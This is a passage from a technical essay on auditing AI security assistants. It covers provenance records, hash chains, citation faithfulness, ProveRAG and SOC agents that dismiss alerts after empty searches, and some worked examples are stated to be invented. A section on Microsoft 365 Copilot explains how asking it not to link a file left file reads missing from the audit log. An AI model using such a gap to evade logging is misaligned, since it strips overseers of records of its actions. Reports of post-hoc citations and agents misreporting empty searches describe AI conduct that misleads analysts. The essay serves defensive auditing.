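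The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) sets limits on sharing:

| Marking | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

STIX can attach a marking to a whole object or to individual fields. An answer should take the strictest marking of any passage in the prompt, because the record cannot rule out that a given passage shaped the answer. This rule will sometimes restrict an answer that contains nothing sensitive. Sending a TLP:RED passage to a model at an outside provider may also break the marking before the model answers.

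Internal pages usually have no reliability rating. An auditor should treat the reliability of an unrated page as unknown, even when the page belongs to the auditor's own company.

### The record for claim (b)

Suppose the alert on FIN-07 went off on 8 September 2026 and the system stored the following record. All the details are invented.

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The address 203.0.113.45 belongs to the company's backup provider." |
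| Source | Internal wiki, page "Backup provider: network addresses", revision 7 |
| Author | An administrator in the infrastructure team |
| Times | Revision saved 3 September 2024; page indexed 7 September 2026, 23:00; passage retrieved 8 September 2026, 02:16 |
| Hash | SHA-256 value of revision 7, with a preserved copy of the page |
| Rating and marking | No reliability rating; internal use only |
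| Query | "203.0.113.45 owner backup", over wiki pages and tickets of any date; 14 passages returned |
| Passages in the prompt | 1: address list from the page above; 2: backup schedule; 3: backup contacts |
| Passages left out | 4: storage costs; 5: ticket "Backup provider moves to new addresses", 11 June 2026; nine others |
| Model and settings | Model build of 19 August 2026; full prompt attached; temperature 0 |
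| Tool calls and errors | Wiki and ticket search completed; lookup in the public address registry timed out, with no second attempt |
| Intermediate summary | "Destination is backup provider (wiki)." |
| Human edits and approval | Analyst on shift opened the answer at 02:18; no edits or approval yet |

The assistant answered that the address "belongs" to the provider, but the record shows that its source was a page last saved two years earlier. If the record had included only the time of retrieval or indexing, the page would have looked current. The intermediate summary shows where the date was lost, because it omits the date and the assistant wrote the final answer from it.

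The ticket in fifth place suggests that the page is out of date as well as old. The model never received the ticket because the system passes on only the first three passages. The auditor can also follow up the failed lookup in the public registry, which would have named the organisation that holds the address. The answer does not mention that the lookup failed.

The record does not show who uses the address now, and the provider may have kept the old addresses alongside the new ones. The analyst still has to read the ticket, repeat the lookup or ask the colleague who runs the backups. But the analyst now knows what to ask, and knows that claim (b) can't support closing the alert until someone has answered the question.

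Even the date of the last edit can mislead. If someone had corrected a spelling mistake on the page in August 2026, the page would have shown a recent date even though the address on it was two years old. If the wiki keeps a revision history, the system can look up when the line containing the address last changed and store that date too.

### What tamper evidence proves

An attacker with an administrator's account, or an employee who wants to hide a mistake, may be able to edit the record. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The system computes the hash of each record together with the hash before it:

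hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. Changing record 5 changes h₅, and therefore every later hash as well. The weakness is that someone who controls the whole log can recompute all the hashes from record 5 onwards. They can also delete the last ten records and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. The system should therefore send the latest hash at regular intervals to separate storage that the log's administrators cannot alter.

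A digital signature adds evidence of who sealed the record. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. NovaFabric combines signatures with an outside timestamp and a log that only allows additions, and it detected all three kinds of tampering that its author tried. Such protection is still uncommon. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili reviewed the documentation of 11 tracing tools in June 2026, none offered tamper evidence for stored traces. Wang and colleagues also found that the research they surveyed rarely reported it.

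These methods prove that a record has not changed since the system sealed it, but not that it was true or complete at that moment. If revision 7 of the wiki page gives the wrong address, the chain preserves that error. Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check in NovaFabric will detect it. An incomplete record can also carry a valid signature. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric captured every expected call to a model or an MCP tool but only about 65% of all the evidence the scenarios required, because it does not yet record some types of event.

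### The Copilot logging gap

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, shows how a log can be incomplete without any tampering. When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally shows that Copilot accessed the file for the user. In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that the file was sometimes missing from the log. He could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file, as he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Copilot still summarised the file, and according to heise online's *AI assistant*, the request left an empty log entry. A customer who checked only that every request produced an entry would have found nothing wrong.

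The evidence for the gap is good, although much of it comes from Korman. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* reports that Michael Bargury, of the security firm Zenity, disclosed the same issue at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix, in which an independent specialist asked Copilot to summarise a document without a link or reference and found the file in the audit record. This confirms that the log worked after the fix, but it is not an independent test of the original flaw. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* still describes the flaw as alleged. According to Korman, Microsoft rated the issue "important", declined to give it a CVE identifier and told him it had no plans to inform customers.

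The case shows that a system can keep logs and still not be auditable. Logging was switched on, but whether the file appeared in the log depended on how the request was worded. Tamper evidence would not have helped, because an entry that omits the file can still have a valid signature. There may also have been no second record to compare, since Korman notes that when Copilot reads a file, the log shows a Copilot interaction instead of the usual event for a user opening a file. The fix could not restore the missing references, so an investigator who relies on Copilot records from before 18 August 2025 cannot treat a file's absence as proof that nobody read it.

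A similar problem later appeared in Copilot Studio. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that from at least 29 August 2025 the product failed to log four administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. One of them was switching off the detailed log of an agent's conversations. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four by early October, but in November two were again missing from the logs in tests at Datadog, the monitoring company where Knowles did the research. Logging of those two was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

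A SOC can look for such gaps by testing the log as it would test a detection rule. It asks the assistant a question that requires a known file, rewords the question several times, and checks that the file appears in the log each time. It should repeat the test after updates, since the Copilot Studio events disappeared again after a successful fix. Where possible, the wiki and the SIEM should keep their own records of what the assistant read, so that an auditor can compare them with the assistant's log.

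Some organisations discover during an incident that they have no logs. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), incident responder Brandy Wityak says her team has often asked for logs and been told three days later that the organisation couldn't find them or had never stored them.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The assistant may give a different answer when asked the same question again, even if the wiki and the logs have not changed since the alert. A language model calculates a probability for each next fragment of text and usually picks among them partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable fragment, which should produce the same answer every time.

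In practice, a language model often doesn't give the same answer when asked the same question again. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In a common number format, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises work at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab on why this affects users. A provider processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. The same question may therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how many other requests are in the batch. If two text fragments are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

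*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations on several types of processor and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A rerun is therefore most likely to change the verdict when the model gives "benign" and "uncertain" similar probabilities. For an agent, one changed word can also lead to a different search and then to different evidence.

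Identical reruns are possible in principle. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained exactly the same output 1,000 times from a small model by using special calculation routines, which made it considerably slower. Customers of a hosted model usually can't choose such routines. The provider may also replace the model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. OpenAI exposes a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice such changes, and the record should include a fingerprint where one is available.

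The dependable approach is to store the model's actual responses and the raw result of every tool call. An investigator can then replay the run without calling the model again. NovaFabric replayed stored model responses in all ten of its test scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because the replay did not substitute stored tool results for live ones. A SOC assistant depends on tool results at almost every step. For FIN-07, the replay would need the wiki passages and the SIEM's output from 8 September as well as the model's text.

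A rerun can still test whether a verdict is stable. If the assistant calls the alert benign in 12 of 20 reruns and uncertain in the other eight, the analyst learns that the verdict was unstable, but not why the assistant originally reached it.

### Volume, personal data and access

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates how much storage these records need. If each run records a thousand transfers at 512 bytes each, one run produces about half a megabyte, and a million runs a day produce about half a terabyte a day. At half a megabyte per alert, a SOC that gave its assistant 1,000 alerts a day would store about 190 gigabytes a year. Raw tool results and copies of pages are extra and may take much more space, although the SOC needs to store each version of a page only once, however many answers use it.

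Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical for a large organisation such as a bank. They add that the data are spread among several parties that do not share them. For a SOC with a thousand alerts a day, getting the data from those parties is probably harder than storing it. The company may control the SIEM and the wiki while one supplier hosts the assistant and another runs the model, so the contracts have to specify who stores which fields and how quickly the SOC can get them.

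A provenance record also contains personal data. The record for FIN-07 could include the name of the person who uses the workstation, the sites they visited and the files they opened, along with the analyst's questions and working times. Log lines may contain passwords or access keys. Software can remove some of these before storage. In a small but encouraging test, NovaFabric's rules removed all 14 types of credential that its author had planted and left nine harmless lookalikes in place.

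Removing a value can also destroy evidence. Without the address in claim (b), an auditor cannot check who owns it. Replacing the address with its hash offers little protection, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the match. A hash that also depends on a secret key resists this attack, and the SOC can give the key to an investigator who needs it.

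The finished log would help an intruder by showing which alerts the SOC closed, which searches it ran and which systems sent it no data. It can also create legal work. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a record of the files Copilot consulted could lead an opposing party in a lawsuit to demand those files. These are reasons to restrict who can read the text, but investigators need working access during an incident, so the SOC should test investigators' permissions in advance.

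Deleting records early reduces these risks, but an intrusion may not be discovered until months later. Microsoft keeps its audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, so an investigation that starts on day 200 would find them deleted unless the customer had exported them. One compromise is to delete the full text after a set period and keep the identifiers, versions, times and hashes for longer. An investigator could still see that claim (b) came from revision 7 of a page from 2024, and could verify a copy of that page if the wiki had kept one.

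## Whether the cited evidence supports the answer

A provenance record can show which passages the model received and which of them the answer cites, but someone still has to compare each cited passage with the claim. A passage supports a claim if a reader can conclude from the passage alone, without relying on prior knowledge, that the claim is true. A wiki line saying that backups run nightly at 02:00 does not support the claim that 203.0.113.45 belongs to the backup provider, even if both statements are true.

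### Citation precision and recall

Researchers summarise the citations in an answer with two numbers:

citation recall = claims that their cited passages support / claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits both measures to Liu and colleagues, who found that AI search engines frequently cite sources that do not support their claims. Suppose an assistant gives the following invented answer about the Log4Shell flaw and a company's web server:

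| Claim | Citations | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell is CVE-2021-44228 | NVD entry, supplier's notice | 2 of 2 |
| Its severity score is 10.0 | NVD entry | 1 of 1 |
| An attacker can use it to run code on a server | NVD entry, article on patching schedules | 1 of 2 |
| Our web server runs an affected version | NVD entry | 0 of 1 |
| Nobody has exploited it here | None | None |

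Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 0.60. Four of the six citations support their claim, so precision is 0.67. The two unsupported claims are about the company's own systems. The analyst most needs to know about those systems but can't use the NVD to verify claims about them.

Precision or recall alone can be misleading. If the answer kept only the citation for the severity score, precision would rise to 1 and recall would fall to 0.2. Citations for trivial statements also distort the average. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cites several documents for the word "novel" and for the title, which the user already knew, but none for the duration, "three months".

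Recall also differs from DeepFaith's score F, which counts a claim as supported if anything in the evidence supports it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims had support only in pages the agent had retrieved but never cited. An auditor who checked only the cited pages would have marked those claims as unsupported.

### How often citations hold up

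Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurement, in *Cited but Not Verified*. They gave research questions to 14 models that could search the web, then used software to pair each citation with the sentences it covered and to fetch the cited page. They checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the stated facts, using a model for the last two checks.

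For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right subject, but the share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the models were allowed to search more, with the limit on tool calls raised from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed almost as high. The same drop in accuracy could also happen in SOCs whose agents run many lookups on one alert.

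The method may overcount failures. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. It also scored each source separately, so a sentence that needed two sources together could fail twice. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, which is a small sample for a comparison of 14 models.

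In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which citations go wrong. They studied three systems in which several agents search the web and pass notes to each other until a main agent assembles a report. They checked a sample of each agent's sentences against the material that agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the component that copied extracts word for word made mistakes in 3.8% of them. When the same component summarised all the pages from a search together, 62% of its sentences contained mistakes. In another system, MS-Agent, summaries of single pages had an error rate of only 0.9%, so summarising in itself was not the cause.

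In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the faults arose when the main agent assembled the report. About 31% of the main agent's errors were invented content, and the rest were citation errors. The researchers then told the main agent to avoid uncited information and replaced the intermediate notes with original extracts. These changes raised citation recall by about five percentage points but left most of the problem in place. The sample covered 20 research questions, none of them about a SOC. Still, the note "Destination is backup provider (wiki)" in the FIN-07 record is the same kind of intermediate text, and it omits the page's date.

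Scores from different studies are hard to compare because "support" can be a strict or a lenient test. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the prompt for the judging model defines "fully supported" as "most information in the statement" having support. A sentence with eight correct details and one wrong version number could pass. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses separate checks for different levels of support. The first requires only that the cited document exists and is on the right topic, and a later one covers claims that go beyond their source. A SOC that buys a tool with a "citation accuracy" score should therefore ask for the judging model's prompt.

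### Truth, support and use

People often treat three separate properties as one. The claim may be true, the cited passage may support it, and the model may have used that passage to produce it. A citation is faithful if the model in fact used the passage. Wallat and colleagues define the term more narrowly and require the passage to support the statement as well. Keeping use and support apart makes it possible to describe a model that used a passage and misread it. Claim (b), about the owner of the address, could have come about in any of these ways:

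| What happened | Claim is true | Passage supports it | Model used the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model copied the address from a current page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model copied it from an outdated page | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model misread the line for a different address | No | No | Yes |
| The model guessed correctly and cited a page that agrees | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model guessed correctly and cited the backup schedule | Yes | No | No |

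An auditor can read the passage to establish whether it supports the answer. Establishing whether the answer is true takes further evidence, such as a lookup in the public address registry. It is hardest to establish whether the model used the passage, because the cases in the first and fourth rows can produce the same answer with the same citation.

### Citations attached after the fact

Whether a citation can be faithful depends partly on when the system adds it. Some systems write the answer first and then search for a matching passage. Others retrieve passages, write an answer without citations, and then run a second search for sources. Wallat and colleagues call the citations in both designs unfaithful by construction because they play no part in producing the answer. A model that writes the answer and the citations together may cite faithfully, but it may also answer from its training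 and then pick a passage that fits, which the researchers call post-rationalization.

The researchers tested for this in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that had carried a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. The added phrase was no good reason to cite that passage, but the model cited it 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

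In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on smaller models and added a missing control, with the passage unaltered. The control matters most for passages that the first answer had already cited for something else. If a citation anywhere in the new answer counts, the rate is 100% even without planted words, because the test selects passages that the model already cites. A high raw rate for such passages, such as the 55% for Command R+, may therefore be weak evidence that the planted words had an effect.

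For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was zero, so the effect was real, though smaller than in the original study. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 2.9% in a set based on other web text. In one case, the model correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the researchers copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the summary instead. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse.

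The test shows that matching words can attract a citation, but it does not show directly where the answer came from. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, in which the model is following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are in the passage. They did not check by hand how often that reading applies.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, approached the question from inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then moved internal values from one run to the other to see which of them changed the model's tendency to start a citation. Much depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also occurred in the document. When the researchers amplified the components they had identified, they restored more than 90% of missing citations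 with negligible effect on the answers. This suggests that the decision to cite is partly separate from the production of the answer. The evidence comes from one small model and mostly from questions about single facts, and a SOC that rents a hosted model cannot inspect it in this way.

An analyst can close one ticket without knowing whether a citation is faithful. If the cited page is current and correct and names the owner of the address, the analyst can rely on it, however the model arrived at its claim. Faithfulness matters more for later tickets, because an assistant that guesses and then attaches a citation may repeat the same answer after someone has corrected the wiki. A SOC can test for this by changing the relevant fact in a copy of the passage and running the question again. Wallat and colleagues point out that a model that relied on the passage should then change its answer or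 find other grounds for it.

### ProveRAG, step by step

*ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues, 2025) describes a security tool that checks its own answers against sources. The analyst supplies a CVE identifier, and the tool explains how an attacker could exploit the flaw and how to mitigate it.

1. *Retrieve.* The software opens the flaw's NVD entry, the matching CWE page and the pages to which the NVD entry links.
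2. *Summarise.* The model decides whether each page is relevant to exploitation or mitigation and, if so, summarises it for that question.
3. *Generate.* The model writes the answer from the summaries.
4. *Judge.* The model compares the answer with text from the original pages. It gives the answer one label, explains the label, and quotes the matching or conflicting parts of the answer and the sources.

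The possible labels are "true positive" for an answer that fully and accurately reflects the sources, "false positive" for one with incorrect or unsupported content (a hallucination), and "false negative" for one that omits something in the sources. Using the original pages in step 4 is a good choice because an error in a summary would look like evidence to a judge that saw only the summaries.

The researchers tested ProveRAG on 482 flaws from 2024, all with a severity score of at least 9.0 and an entry in the CWE catalogue. They used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for every step. Its training data ended in October 2023, before these flaws were published. The table shows how many answers the judge accepted as true positives.

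| Method | Exploitation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, without retrieval | 51 (11%) | 29 (6%) |
| ProveRAG | 460 (95%) | 384 (80%) |
| ProveRAG with the Aqua database | 479 (99%) | 469 (97%) |

Retrieval accounted for most of the improvement on exploitation, because an NVD entry usually describes how an attack works. The judge labelled the remaining 22 ProveRAG answers as hallucinations. Mitigation was harder because NVD entries contain less about it, and CWE pages give advice for a whole class of weakness rather than the particular flaw. The judge found 66 hallucinations and 32 omissions in the mitigation answers. With the Aqua Vulnerability Database, which sets out exploitation steps and mitigations for each flaw in a regular structure, it found no hallucinations and 13 omissions.

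### What the percentages measure

The percentages measure how often gpt-4o-mini rated its own answer as agreeing with the sources. Fayyazi and colleagues examined accepted answers by hand and describe the system as a conservative analyst. They also report that when the evidence was long, the judge sometimes wrongly labelled a largely correct answer as a hallucination or an omission. They do not say how often, so the 80% for mitigation may be too low.

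The judge can also accept faulty answers. If the model misreads a sentence while summarising a page, it may misread it again while judging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 98% of sound answers and 90% of faulty ones. If a quarter of the answers were faulty, it would still accept 96% of all answers. ProveRAG's judge does not accept every kind of fault that often, since it rejected 89% of the exploitation answers written without retrieval. But the model had no information about those vulnerabilities, and a missing description is easier to notice than one wrong number in a good answer.

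The score also depends on the evidence given to the judge. The judge accepted 476 exploitation answers from the summarising method when its evidence was only the NVD and CWE, and 460 when the researchers added the linked pages. They added Aqua to the material for both writing and judging the answers. The rise to 97% therefore shows that the model can restate a well-organised page, which is useful but is not independent evidence that Aqua's advice is correct.

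The researchers repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, and the accepted shares were 69% and 74%. The model refused to answer for 40 flaws. It also had trouble with the judging instructions. In one published example, it labelled an answer as an omission, and the only reason it gave was that the flaw was known and public. The lower scores therefore reflect both weaker answers and weaker judging.

### Two published answers

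The first example concerns CVE-2024-0244, a flaw in Canon printers. ProveRAG's mitigation answer recommends updating the firmware "to versions beyond 03.07, as advised by Canon", and the judge labelled the answer a true positive. The excerpt it quoted as evidence tells customers to install the latest firmware and restrict network access, but does not contain the number 03.07.

The version number is correct. NVD's *CVE-2024-0244* (2024) lists firmware "v03.07 and earlier" as affected, and ProveRAG had retrieved that page. However, the quoted evidence does not support the claim. Trusting the label would cause no harm here, but an analyst who tried to verify the number from the excerpt would have to search the pages again, which the excerpt was supposed to make unnecessary. If the model had written 03.70 by mistake, the analyst could not have caught the error from the excerpt.

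The same answer recommends programming languages that prevent buffer overflows, in which a program writes data beyond the memory set aside for it. The excerpt supports this recommendation because it includes general advice from the CWE page. But that advice is for the people who write the printer's software. A company that merely owns the printer cannot follow it, so the recommendation is useless to the person who asked, even though the evidence fully supports it.

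The second example is CVE-2024-0338, a flaw in XAMPP, a package for running a web server. NVD's *CVE-2024-0338* describes a buffer overflow in version 8.2.4 and earlier that lets an attacker run code by passing an overly long argument. Without retrieval, the model wrote only that attackers could "exploit a flaw in the system" and that this might lead to unauthorised access or altered data. The judge called this a hallucination.

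The label "omission" would fit the study's own definitions better, because the judge's explanation mostly lists what the answer left out, namely the product, the type of flaw and the method of attack. The claims the answer does make are consistent with the record. *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in XAMPP*, from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute that coordinated the disclosure, rates the possible damage to both confidentiality and integrity as high. There is some case for the judge's label, since the answer's sentence would fit almost any serious flaw and the model had evidently guessed.

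The answer fails under either label, so the 11% does not change, but the count of hallucinations might. In the test without retrieval, the judge labelled 400 exploitation answers as hallucinations and only 31 as omissions. If many of the 400 were vague in the same way, the count overstates how often the model invented details. This matters because an analyst can see that a vague answer is useless, while an invented detail may look convincing.

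### "It cites its sources, so it can be verified"

This argument for trusting an assistant needs three premises:

1. Every claim that matters has a citation.
2. The citation leads to the text the model received, and the analyst is able to open it.
3. The analyst can tell from that text whether it supports the claim, without repeating the whole investigation.

The conclusion follows if all three hold, but they hold only for some claims. Claim (d) on FIN-07, the verdict with its 95%, has no citation. Onweller and colleagues found that working links are common, but an analyst given a link to a long page may still have to search for the relevant line. ProveRAG quotes the relevant text, but in the Canon example it joins fragments from several pages and lists the pages together at the end, so the reader cannot see which fragment came from which page.

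The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because "can be verified" does not mean "is correct". To get from one to the other, the argument needs further premises:

4. The cited passage does support the claim.
5. The source is correct and current.
6. Someone has checked both.

The fact-check scores of 39% to 77% are direct evidence that premise 4 can't be taken for granted. The 2024 wiki page shows how premise 5 can fail even when premise 4 holds. Premise 6 depends on how analysts behave under time pressure. The list does not include faithful citation, because an analyst can use a good source to verify a claim even if the model never used that source.

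### Who or what should do the checking

Asking the same model to judge its answer is the cheapest option, and ProveRAG's results suggest that it catches gross failures. But the judge then has the same weaknesses as the writer, and research cited by Onweller and colleagues has found that model judges tend to favour their own output. They do not accept everything, however. When Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge chapters that the same model had written in MS-Agent, it found mistakes in 61.6% of the sampled sentences.

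Using a different model as the judge removes one source of shared error, though two models may have learned similar habits from similar training text. Hirsch and colleagues compared their judge with people on 50 sentences from AI-Q, using six possible labels. The judge's label matched the human label in 76% of cases, a score of 0.62 after correction for chance. Two people working independently scored 0.71 on the same measure, before a third settled their disagreements. The judge's agreement with people was thus not far below the agreement between two people, but with only 50 sentences its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%.

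Exact matching needs no model. A program extracts every identifier from the answer, such as addresses, file hashes, CVE numbers and version numbers, and searches for each one in the cited passage. It would have flagged 03.07 in the Canon excerpt and the subdomain that the Companion made up. But it does not check meaning. The address 203.0.113.45 would match even in the sentence "203.0.113.45 no longer belongs to our backup provider", and the four words planted in the cartoon summary would match too. Formatting can also cause false alarms, because analysts often put brackets around the dots in a suspicious address so that nobody clicks on it. The program should convert such variants to one form before comparing them.

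People are best able to notice when an answer changes the meaning of its source, as Google's analysts did with the malware that security software had only partly blocked. But people are slow and make mistakes. Khan and Bhuyan warn that a reader who finds a claim's wording in the cited passage may look no further.

Given these weaknesses, it makes sense to divide the checking between exact matching, a second model and the analyst. Exact matching takes very little computation, so the SOC can run it on every answer. A second model can then compare each claim with its passage and flag doubtful pairs. It should receive the original text and its date, and an instruction to treat a claim as unsupported if any part of it lacks support. The analyst checks the doubtful pairs and every claim the verdict depends on, even if the model has passed it.

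### Claims (a) and (b) on FIN-07

Suppose that the log entry behind claim (a) records that at 02:14 on FIN-07 a process named deploy-agent.exe started the script. It gives no file path and no digital signature for the program. Claim (b) cites the address list on the wiki page, last saved on 3 September 2024. These checks would probably turn out as follows:

| Check | (a) The deployment tool started the script | (b) The address belongs to the backup provider |
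|---|---|---|
| Same model | Passes, because the process has the tool's name | Passes, because the page lists the address under the provider |
| Another model | May object that a name does not prove identity, if the prompt demands strict support | May object that the page is two years old, if the prompt includes the date |
| Exact matching | Finds the machine, the time and the process name | Finds the address, digit for digit |
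| Person | Asks for the program's path and signature, since attackers can rename a file | Asks whether the list is still current |

Both claims pass the automatic checks most easily where they are strongest. Exact matching misses the weak point in each, the word "company's" in (a) and the present tense of "belongs" in (b), because no identifier represents either one.

The SOC can also test whether the citation in (b) is faithful. In a copy of the wiki passage, it changes the last two digits of the address from 45 to 54, then runs the question several times with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the assistant still claims that 203.0.113.45 belongs to the provider, it was not relying on that line. If it stops making the claim, it probably was relying on the line, but the test does not show who owns the address today.

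The cited evidence fully supports two narrower claims. The log records that a process named deploy-agent.exe started the script at 02:14, and the page shows that in September 2024 the wiki listed 203.0.113.45 as an address of the backup provider. If the assistant had worded its answer this way, the analyst could have seen what was still unknown without opening either source.

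## Missing and conflicting evidence

A single record can justify a malicious verdict. If the EDR data show that the script on FIN-07 read the payroll folder and sent a large file to an unknown address, the analyst has grounds to act whatever the other logs contain. A benign verdict needs more evidence. Positive evidence, such as a software update that the IT department had scheduled for 02:14, can partly support it, but the verdict also implies that several things did not happen: the script took no data, nobody tampered with the deployment tool, and no intruder reached another machine.

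Checking citations cannot test a claim that something did not happen, because logs don't record non-events such as a file not being stolen. The closest thing to a source is a search that returned nothing, and its value depends on what it covered. Google's analysts could spot omissions because they had the whole ticket in front of them, but the evidence on a live alert may be in systems that the assistant never searched.

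### When a search finds nothing

"Nothing was found" describes a search, while "nothing is there" describes the network. The step from one to the other depends on how likely the search was to find a trace of an attack if there had been one. Call that probability s, and let π be the probability of an attack before the search. If the search never returns a false hit, the probability of an attack after an empty result is

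P = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π).

Suppose that the probability of an attack before the query, π, is 10%, and that s is the probability that the query would find evidence of an attack if there were one. If s is 95%, an empty result lowers the probability of an attack to about 0.6%. If s is 50%, the probability falls only to about 5%. If the query failed, s is zero and the probability stays at 10%. The assistant might write "no other connections found" in all three cases.

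The main limit on s is coverage, the share of the relevant data that the search actually read. Coverage can fall short in at least six ways:

| Cause | How it could affect FIN-07 | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time window | The query covers 30 hours instead of 30 days | Start and end times of the query as run |
| Truncated results | The SIEM returns ten machines and drops the eleventh | Row limit and total number of matches |
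| Sensor off | The firewall sent no logs for three days | Number of events per day |
| Failed query | The search timed out, and the assistant reported no matches | Error messages and completion status |
| Source never connected | The SIEM has no records from laptops outside the office | The company's list of machines, compared with those in the logs |
| Passage ranked too low | The ticket about new addresses came fifth, and the model received three passages | The full ranking and the cut-off |

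Ordinary settings can cause large losses of evidence. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a query that kept only the ten most frequent results and silently dropped the eleventh of the attackers' control servers. In another test in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4 found 50% of the expected items when given three passages per question and 100% when given seven.

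Agents tend to treat an empty search result as a sign that an alert is harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compares five common ways of organising an agent, all with GPT-4.1. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned no records, but 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned something.

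Across the five designs, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after their searches returned no records, and 211 of those alerts (18%) were attacks. Attacks made up the same share of the whole sample, so the dismissed alerts were as likely to be attacks as alerts picked at random.

Longer investigations did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its queries came back empty and 11.9% after two empty results. The empty results may not have caused the dismissals, since an attack that leaves few searchable records may be harder to recognise anyway. The sample was also narrow, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web server errors.

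The researchers' own triage agent, which keeps a running ledger, has a stricter rule for closing alerts. It may close one only if it has positive evidence of benign activity or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify doing so. The agent missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The best of the five designs missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The rule may not explain the whole improvement, because the agent also has separate challenge and judging steps. The researchers designed the agent after studying failures on the same 1,247 alerts, so it still needs to be tested on other attacks.

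### A coverage statement for claim (c)

Suppose the system had attached the following statement to claim (c), that no other machine contacted 203.0.113.45 in the last 30 days. The details are invented:

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Question | Which machines connected to 203.0.113.45? |
| Period | 9 August 2026, 02:14, to 8 September 2026, 02:14 |
| Source searched | Office firewall logs, covering 512 of the company's 640 machines |
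| Gap in the source | No records for 22, 23 and 24 August |
| Source not searched | EDR records of the 128 laptops used outside the office, which the SIEM does not receive |
| Completion | Finished at 02:17 without errors; newest firewall record from 02:15 |
| Result | One machine, FIN-07; row limit 1,000 |

The search covered 512 machines for 27 days, out of 640 machines for 30 days. Coverage was therefore

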